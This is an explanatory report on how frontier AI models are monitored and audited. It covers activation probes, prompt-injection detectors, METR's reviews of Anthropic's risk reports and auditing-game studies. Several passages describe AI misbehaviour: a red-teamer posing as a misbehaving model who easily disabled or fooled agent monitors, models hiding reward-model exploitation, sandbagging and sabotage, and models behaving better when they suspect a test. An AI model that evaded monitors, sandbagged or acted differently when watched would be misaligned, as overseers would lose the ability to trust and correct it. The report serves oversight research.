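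IBM's vLLM Hook, which recomputes attention for chosen heads, adds little running time when a researcher already knows which heads to examine. One use is detecting prompt injection, in which text that the model reads, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to hijack it. Ko and colleagues' example settings for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B list 41 attention heads and save only the last token's query. The detector measures how much attention these heads pay to the original instructions, and a low value suggests an attack. Ko and Chen (2026) report in *vLLM.hook* that the detector raised the running time from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds, about 1%. Asking the model in a second call whether the prompt was an attack added 9%.

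Yu and colleagues got a very different result for the same version of the plugin. Even at one request per second, it took 10 to 15 times as long as plain vLLM to produce the first token. This is probably mainly because they saved every layer's hidden states, while IBM's example needs only a few heads and one query. According to IBM's plugin page, *vLLM.hook*, saving only the last token is much faster than saving all of them. IBM has since rebuilt the plugin to work with CUDA graphs, so Yu and colleagues' result isn't a good guide to the current version. Ko and colleagues describe the new version's overhead as small but give no measurements.

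vLLM now has its own way of saving hidden states, but it was designed for speculative decoding and requires loading a draft model, which leaves less memory for the KV cache. Ko and Chen surveyed more than 600 conference papers and put this feature's "programmability" at 12%, against 100% for their own plugin. They don't explain how they counted, so the exact figures mean little. But the feature clearly can't supply attention patterns or change an activation, and many published methods need one or the other.

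### Recording can change the answer

A hook that only reads activations can still slightly change the model's output. Inference engines often merge several operations into one and keep the intermediate results at 32-bit precision. A hook placed between two of these operations forces the GPU to write those results to memory, usually in a 16-bit format, and the next operation continues from the rounded values. The usual 16-bit format has no value between 1 and 1.0078, so 1.003 is rounded to 1.

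Yu and colleagues tested whether hooks change the output of Qwen3 0.6B. Most hooks left the output identical bit for bit, but hooks on the queries and keys changed it. With 32-bit numbers throughout, no hooks changed the output.

If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. An investigator who adds hooks to find out why a model gave a harmful answer might therefore not get that answer again. A company could avoid this by leaving the same hooks on all the time, so users and investigators get the same model.

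### Probes that run beside the model

Monitoring usually requires only a judgement about an activation, such as a probe's score. If the GPU computes that score right after the layer the probe reads, the activation never has to leave the GPU. In the Llama example, a four-byte score replaces 8 kilobytes per token for one layer, or 262 kilobytes for all of them. Blum and colleagues leave the results on the GPU until the end of each forward pass, when the engine has to communicate with the CPU anyway. Their system reduced throughput by an average of 1.8% across nine monitoring and steering methods and four models with up to 123 billion parameters.

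In their work on the probes Google runs on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues found that a probe works best together with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best setting passed on about 8% of prompts and made fewer errors than Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. The study covers only users' prompts and leaves probes on the model's answers to future work.

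In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. It is less clear how widely Anthropic uses these probes. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic has deployed the same kind of two-stage system as Google. Blum and colleagues write only that Anthropic has evaluated one on production traffic.

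The most detailed public measurements come from Reflection AI, which monitors whether its model Beam is helping with cyberattacks. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters that reads one layer and scores every token in prompts and answers. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation, so it can account for earlier messages without rereading them. The server releases each token to the user only after the probe has scored it.

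Scoring a token takes about 1/67,000 of the arithmetic that Beam needs to process it, but the monitoring still added noticeable overhead. The table gives results for 64 simultaneous users, with Beam running on four B300 GPUs.

| Setup | Loss of throughput | Median time to complete a response |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | – | 3.16 s |
| Probe on one of Beam's GPUs | 4.8% | 3.72 s |
| Probe on a fifth GPU | 0.6% | 3.50 s |

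The paper's abstract gives only the 0.6% figure, but adding the fifth GPU lowers throughput per GPU by about 20%. Sharing a GPU is therefore more cost-effective unless several copies of Beam can use the same scoring GPU. Users also wait 11% to 18% longer for a complete response, largely because of scheduling and waiting for scores.

Alfano and colleagues report that the probe caught 93% of harmful passages, compared with 73% for Kimi K3 reading the text. That comparison overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe also flagged more harmless passages (10.8% against 7.2%) and the two were almost level at identifying conversations that contained something harmful (94% against 93%). In a replay of recorded attacks, the probe reduced the share that succeeded unnoticed from 8.3% to 0.6%, but the attacker hadn't been able to adapt to it.

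Running sparse autoencoders (SAEs) this way uses much more of the server's capacity because their dictionaries take up GPU memory. Blum and colleagues found that an SAE on one layer increased the time between tokens by 3% to 9%, and SAEs on five layers by 14% to 43%. On Llama 3.1 70B, five SAEs took up 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs. Turning them off and giving the memory back to the KV cache let the server handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

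A probe's score measures only what its developers trained the probe to detect. If they want to look for something else a month later, the activations are gone. But the text of a conversation takes only a few bytes per token, so a company can keep the text and, if its privacy rules allow, run suspicious conversations through the model again with more hooks attached. As in Goodfire's harvest, this needs only prefill and recovers nearly the same activations.

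## What outside evaluators of closed models have been able to inspect

All the tools from Garçon to DMI-Lib run on the servers that hold the model's weights. For Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's main models, the developer controls those servers, so outside evaluators see only what the company agrees to show them. Sometimes that is just the model's answers, and sometimes it also includes the reasoning text the model writes before answering, or the company's internal documents and data. White-box access, the ability to read and change activations, is much less often documented publicly.

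### METR's access since 2025

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has published an unusual amount about its access to them. It has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and the companies gave it access to models and tokens to run them.

When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's reasoning text and received OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". METR's Lucas Sato later said the public report left out some longer extracts from the reasoning, details of the checklist, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions. Reasoning text can reveal a lot about why a model did something, but the model writes it and can give misleading explanations, as Singhal and Kumar's Gemma model did when it invented justifications.

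METR also began to review Anthropic's own safety arguments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts, internal materials and written answers, and let METR interview staff, so METR could compare the published argument with some of the evidence behind it. METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

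In the next review, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. METR also drew on its own tests of the model, including an estimate of how long a software task Opus 4.6 can complete.

In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that models automating research and development (R&D) posed very little risk of catastrophe. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) lists the non-public evidence METR used and concludes that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the published evidence alone (METR, 2026). Public readers therefore had good reason to doubt Anthropic's conclusion, but could not see the evidence that might have changed their minds.

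METR has also tested safeguards from inside companies. One of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal systems, acting as a misbehaving model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR (2026) reports that disabling or fooling the monitors took only modest effort. However, the researcher's notes and brainstorming were not monitored and would have revealed the plan almost at once, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same. In October 2026, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found new vulnerabilities.

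METR's broader *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. The table lists these evaluations and two from autumn 2026 that need more explanation.

| Published | What METR evaluated | What METR had access to |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-5 | answers, reasoning text, checklist |
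| October 2025 | Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | unredacted drafts, internal materials, written answers, interviews |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 | five withheld passages, METR's own tests |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's monitoring of its agents | internal systems, for three weeks |
| 2026 | Agents used inside four companies | non-public company information |
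| May 2026 | Anthropic's argument about automated R&D | non-public evidence |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's argument about misalignment | internal version of the risk report |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | the monitoring system, for three weeks |
| November 2026 | The speed of Anthropic's research | internal data and interviews, over eleven weeks |

METR has clearly gained access to more documents, data and company systems, but none of these entries includes activations or gradients. METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026.

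### Outsiders test behaviour while developers look inside

The September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, shows how companies and outsiders have divided the work. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, studied the model's behaviour, while Anthropic did the white-box work, which examines a model's internals. Anthropic's researchers found internal representations related to being tested, suppressed them with steering, and saw misaligned behaviour increase in some cases.

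That experiment addresses a problem that behavioural tests handle badly. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Outside testers can read a suspicion that the model writes down, but they need access to its activations to weaken the suspicion and run the test again.

Government testers have sometimes had access to more than the public version of a product. In 2025 OpenAI let the UK institute test its safeguards against biological misuse using versions of its models with some protections removed, and showed it the reasoning text of the models that monitor conversations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation looked for security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. This access helps testers find ways around a safeguard, which mostly involves trying inputs and seeing what gets through. It is less useful for finding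 out whether a model has a hidden goal.

### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), automated R&D, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, raising it from "very low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the "very low" rating, but wanted to reflect its uncertainty.

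The main steps of Anthropic's argument are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they have kept hidden.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should cause little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts could still exist, but the expected harm from it is low.
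5. Monitoring, sandboxes and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining catastrophes.

For the third step, Anthropic relies on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes, on an examination of how it trained these models, and on its tests of their alignment. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as the models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

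Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions.

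The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples found only in the internal version of the report also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

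Limits on capabilities are temporary, so if a model is safe only because it can't yet carry out a complicated plan, the next model may not be safe. Good evidence of alignment would still have some value as capabilities grow, but METR found that evidence lacking.

Reviewers in this position can look for gaps in an argument and notice when the public version omits something important. They can't rerun an alignment test with different prompts, or fit a probe to see whether the model represents a scenario as a test. Better instrumentation wouldn't have changed this, because Jurkovic and colleagues had no model to instrument.

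Anthropic gave an AI reviewer wider access to the company than METR's reviewers had. According to The Next Web, it asked an instance of its Mythos 5 model to review the risk assessment, with access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Mythos 5 could therefore check statements against records that METR's reviewers never saw. But it was also one of the main models the report covers, so it can't replace an independent reviewer.

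### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster Anthropic has been improving its models and how much of the change is due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, about 28 person-weeks. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment.

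White-box access would have helped little with this question, because a model's activations don't show how many researchers used the model last month or how much compute they had.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

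With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very unsure of this.

METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than undisclosed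 redactions, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations.

The private evidence did expose a problem with Anthropic's public August report, which put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version METR read in private was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, which makes "less than two" an accurate but misleading description of that result.

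The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

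### What the rules require

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose systemic risks, it asks companies to use independent external evaluators unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. After release, evaluators should also have free access to the model's most capable version, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. The depth of access depends on what is appropriate for the risk and the test. A company could therefore meet the Code's requirements for some evaluations without letting outsiders read activations or compute gradients.

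California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to say how much outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't have to involve any. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also focuses on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

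Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Such audits could give outsiders a right of access that doesn't depend on a developer's invitation. Whether they add anything to interpretability depends on what auditors can examine, since an auditor can check that a company followed its own safety framework by reading records and interviewing staff, without inspecting the model.

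Federal law could also override parts of the state rules. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have done this, and the draft leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the draft stronger in some ways than an existing federal proposal and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

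### Evaluators with desks inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

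*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), reports that the six members of the METR team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors. It adds that Anthropic gave them company computers and a place to work, and cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues, who started their review before this arrangement was announced, had neither that access nor that protection from a veto.

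This kind of access could eventually lead to white-box work. Evaluators who can access the company's internal tools and talk to the people who maintain them are much closer to running a steering experiment on Claude than evaluators who receive a report. But Anthropic has been building a more secure way for even its own researchers to access the internals of frontier models, so an employee's access to company systems doesn't necessarily include those internals.

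In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside frontier laboratories. It would also let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.

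Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as a conflict of interest. Amodei had pointed to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, but Gyges replies that a bank can't dismiss its regulator, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

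In its November reports, METR said publicly that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, which is some evidence against the charge about independence. But Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish, which supports the charge about authority. Legislation Amodei proposed two months after Gyges wrote would partly address this by requiring evaluators, but it would not by itself settle who chooses them or what they may publish.

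Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that verifying or auditing something requires a clear claim and an accepted way of checking it, and that research on losing control of AI has not yet produced either. Companies report alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught their models to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that many researchers can debate it and develop standards, instead of relying on the private judgement of a few evaluators. The same argument would apply to white-box evidence. If METR had probed Claude for signs of deception and Anthropic had redacted the details, outsiders could not tell a good probe from one that had learned to recognise the wrong thing.

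## What a white-box audit of a closed frontier model would need

METR's published reviews of closed models rely on documents, interviews and company data. An auditor who also wanted to read and steer a model's activations would need much more from the developer, and the evidence is mixed on whether this would be worth the effort.

### Levels of access

The usual vocabulary comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

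| Access | What the auditor can do | Methods it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | send inputs and read outputs | test sets, hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | also see some internal values, such as token probabilities | attacks guided by those values |
| De facto white-box | run any computation on the model, without copying its weights | probes, steering, gradients, fine-tuning |
| White-box | everything, including copying the weights | all of the above |
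| Outside-the-box | see documents, code, training data and internal test results, and get help from staff | checking how the developer built and tested the model |

De facto white-box access is enough for almost any interpretability method, because an auditor rarely needs a copy of the weights. Structured access lets outsiders run approved kinds of experiments without holding the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites Bucknall and Trager's 2023 report on structured access, among others, for the view that existing APIs lack the depth and flexibility that many audits require. Auditors also need enough time, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats the length of an evaluation as a separate part of access.

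Casper and colleagues mainly argue that black-box tests can prove a failure exists but can't prove that none does. Their example is a model that tells users what they want to hear. An auditor could ask thousands of questions while posing as a conservative and as a liberal, find no difference in the answers, and still miss the prompt that produces one. It would be stronger evidence against such a difference if no classifier could tell from the model's activations which kind of user it was talking to. But a failed probe shows only that one kind of classifier, trained on one set of examples, couldn't tell the users apart.

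### Do internals show what behaviour hides?

Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. In Anthropic's 2025 game, four human teams investigated a model with the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. Its training documents described 52 supposed biases of these programs, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. The model exploited these biases and had learned not to reveal that it was doing so.

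People can play such a game only once, so Anthropic later gave it to AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data found the objective in 13% of runs. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to finding the objective, so the result supports outside-the-box access as much as white-box access. The developers had used this game while building the agent, which may have inflated its score.

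Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a replica of Anthropic's model from Llama 3.3 70B. Asking the original model to continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour had revealed something about its biases in 11.4% of attempts, but this method almost never worked on the replica. One SAE feature was active both when the replica exploited a bias and when it read the documents about biases. The researchers already knew what they were looking for when they achieved this apparent success with white-box methods. The feature also responds to chemistry terms, and the researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the answer.

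Behavioural tests did better than white-box tools in a larger comparison. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI investigator examine them with 13 sets of tools. The investigator identified the behaviour about 37% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and more than 50% of the time with the best tools, which used another model to write many varied prompts. Activation oracles did best among the white-box tools, while SAEs and the logit lens added little on average.

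Some effects were much larger than the averages. In one group of models that subtly argued against AI regulation, an activation oracle raised the success rate from 0% to 88%. The investigator also used good tools too seldom and had trouble telling useful clues from noise, so a skilled person might get more out of an SAE than it did. The two best "black-box" tools had the model write the user's messages or continue plain text without the chat format. Public chat services usually allow neither, so even these results support giving auditors more access than customers get.

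When a model doesn't hide its behaviour, an auditor may not need access to its internals. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The automated reports alone exposed only one saboteur, because averaging across transcripts obscured the incriminating ones for the other two.

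Concealment makes the task much harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK's AISI and other organisations studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The auditors had 160 person-hours to examine five models using chat, transcripts and probes, and they classified one correctly. Across many tasks, the probes detected one sandbagger, which the black-box methods had missed, but they also raised false alarms. The opposing team had trained harmless models to use odd language, such as double negatives, which confused the probes.

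The auditors then had another 80 person-hours in which they could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagger's full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a form of white-box access, and here it was more useful than reading activations.

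All these flaws were deliberate, and most of the models were versions of one 70-billion-parameter Llama, so the results are only a rough guide to deception that might arise by accident in a frontier model. They still suggest that an auditor should run good behavioural tests first and use white-box methods for questions those tests can't settle.

### When the model suspects a test

One such question is whether a model behaves well only because it thinks someone is testing it. On 2 December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which covers its tests of unreleased models. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported this figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

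The 96% figure doesn't mean that the model was sure it was being tested, or that the suspicion changed its behaviour. It would also help to know how often the same suspicion appears during ordinary use. If the rate is just as high there, the suspicion can't explain a difference between the model's behaviour in tests and in use.

To check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, auditors have to change that suspicion. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning. The experiment required the ability to edit the model's reasoning text, which ordinary customers don't have, but it didn't require access to activations.

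Auditors need access to activations to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview showed unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases and mentioned it in only 0.8%. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it benefits from wider access, but these figures came from the developer. Written reasoning may also become less informative. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that, without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models.

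### One audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a closed model knowingly misreports its own work, and whether it does so more often when it doesn't suspect it is being evaluated. In a typical scenario, the model has to repair a program but can't get the tests to pass. It can admit this or claim success.

Developers keep the size of their models secret, so the estimates here are based on Kimi K2 Thinking running on one server with eight GPUs. The model has 61 layers and a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide. The speed for processing existing text is Goodfire's 14,000 tokens per second, and the speed for generating new text is assumed to be 2,000.

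The auditor runs behavioural tests on 1,000 scenarios, five times each, with about 10,000 tokens per run. These tests provide a baseline that the white-box methods have to improve on, and transcripts for the later steps. The auditor needs the model's full reasoning text and a version with fewer safeguards, because refusals would otherwise end many scenarios before they produced useful evidence.

**Probes.** A deception probe needs labelled examples from this model, and they are harder to get than the computing time. An honest mistake and a lie can look identical in a transcript. The auditor can create clearer cases by giving the model a fact and instructing it to deny it, but a probe may then learn to detect the instruction. The training set should therefore also include fiction, role-play, honest errors and the double negatives that caused trouble in the sandbagging game. For 10,000 examples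 of 1,000 tokens, activations from ten layers take up

$$10^7 \times 10 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes},$$

or 1.4 terabytes.

The auditor then has to measure false alarms on honest transcripts. If a probe raises none in $n$ independent honest transcripts, the auditor can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes at least 3,000 honest transcripts. A low rate matters because lies may be rare. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts were deceptive, a probe like the one in *AgentDecept*, with its 2% false-alarm rate, would catch 57 of them and raise about 2,000 false alarms.

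The auditor would need copies of the model with known flaws, because a probe that finds nothing might not work on this model. The developer would fine-tune a copy to give false reports in certain situations, and the auditor would test whether the probe detects them. The probe must pass this test, but it could still miss a flaw that arose by itself, which may look different inside the model from one that was trained in.

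**Steering.** Let $\bar h_{\text{test}}$ be the average activation on prompts that look like tests, and $\bar h_{\text{real}}$ the average on prompts that look like real work. The auditor subtracts the difference between them while the model is generating text:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{test}} - \bar h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model then gives more false reports, its good behaviour probably depended partly on suspecting a test. But a strong push in any direction can damage a model, so the auditor also tries four random vectors of the same length. With three strengths, this makes 15 conditions of 1,000 runs. That is enough to detect a fairly small effect: a rise in false reports from 2% to 4% would be about 2.6 times its standard error.

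**An SAE.** The auditor can use probes and steering to test existing ideas, while an SAE might reveal one nobody had thought of. The auditor can compare the features active in true and false reports, or look at those active just before the model answers, as in the replication of Anthropic's game. If the developer has an SAE, sharing it would save most of the work. Otherwise the auditor needs to collect activations from one layer over 3 billion tokens, as Goodfire did. Training an SAE with 131,072 features would then take about 24 GPU-hours at 40% of an H100's peak speed, and the auditor would probably want several attempts.

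An audit would need earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saved during training. Running the same transcripts through three of these shows when the model began to represent its reports as false, and whether safety training removed that representation or only changed the model's output. A probe trained on the final model may not work on an early one, so each checkpoint may need its own. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that older models are useful to researchers but often become unavailable, so the developer has to agree to keep the checkpoints.

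**Gradients.** The auditor can also use backward passes to search for a small change to the activations that makes the model lie. Casper and colleagues call this a latent space attack, and argue that it can uncover failures that are hard to trigger with text. A large enough change would make any model lie, so the auditor needs to compare the size of the change with the size needed for other models, such as the copies with known flaws.

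| Step | Access to the model | Stored activations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | full reasoning text, fewer safeguards | none | 56 |
| Probes | read ten layers | 1.4 TB | 2 |
| Copies with known flaws | fine-tuning | little | 50 |
| Steering | change several layers during decode | none | 167 |
| SAE | read one layer | 43 TB | 600 |
| Earlier checkpoints | read old versions | little | 24 |
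| Gradients | backward passes | little | 480 |

The total is about 1,400 GPU-hours, or roughly \$4,000 at the \$3 per hour used earlier. Reserving two servers for six weeks would cost \$48,000, mostly for idle time.

The figure for gradients is the least certain. It covers 100 search steps on 500 passages of 2,000 tokens, and assumes that training code is ten times slower than Goodfire's harvest. At the speed of Pettyjohn and colleagues' run on Llama 3.1 405B, the same search would take about 36,000 GPU-hours and cost over \$100,000. An auditor could run the search much faster with the developer's own training code than with a general-purpose library.

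That is one reason the audit needs the developer's engineers. Another is that someone has to know where in the serving code a complete residual stream exists, to avoid mistakes like the one Khatri describes in vLLM. The auditors also need time. Taylor and colleagues' final game took 240 person-hours for five models, but they worked with a familiar open model and had already prepared most of their methods. Four people working full-time for six weeks would have 960 hours.

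### Proof that it is the right model

An audit is worth little if the developer, by mistake or on purpose, connects the auditor to a different model from the one customers use. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can show that the weights didn't change during the audit, but not that customers are using the same file.

The auditor could roughly check whether the public service runs the audited model by sending secret prompts to both and comparing the answers. Token probabilities, if the service provides them, would make the comparison more sensitive. The results would never match exactly because of small numerical differences between servers, so the check would catch a different model more easily than a slightly altered one. A public service may also add filters, hidden instructions or a program that sends some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs to know about all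 of these and when the developer last changed them.

### Four ways to run the audit

| Arrangement | Methods available | Can the developer see the test prompts? | Evidence of which model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | what the interface supports | yes | the developer's word |
| Work on site | nearly all | usually | auditor can inspect systems |
| Developer runs the auditor's code | whatever the developer approves | yes | the developer's word |
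| Sealed hardware | whatever both sides approve | no | cryptographic proof |

**A remote interface** would let auditors work from their own offices, as NDIF's users already do with open models. Like NDIF, it would suit probes and steering better than collecting activations at scale to train SAEs. According to Casper and colleagues, designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure interface is an unsolved problem.

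**Working on site** is the most flexible option. An auditor can read the serving code, ask its author questions and fix a broken hook the same afternoon. Other industries accept the inconvenience of on-site inspection. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Adding access to activations would be a smaller step for the METR team already working inside Anthropic than it would be elsewhere.

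**Sending code to the developer** lets auditors test a model without direct access to it. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor is given a mock model and mock data, develops the tests on them, and submits the finished code to run on the real model. This works well for a fixed test, such as a probe with a threshold chosen in advance, but poorly for exploration, because the auditor must request approval and wait again after each surprising result. The developer also sees the tests and reports the results.

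**Sealed hardware**, also called a secure enclave, encrypts data so that no one outside it can read it, including the owner of the building. The chip produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of exactly what software it is running. The developer can load the weights and the auditor can load the test prompts without either seeing the other's data.

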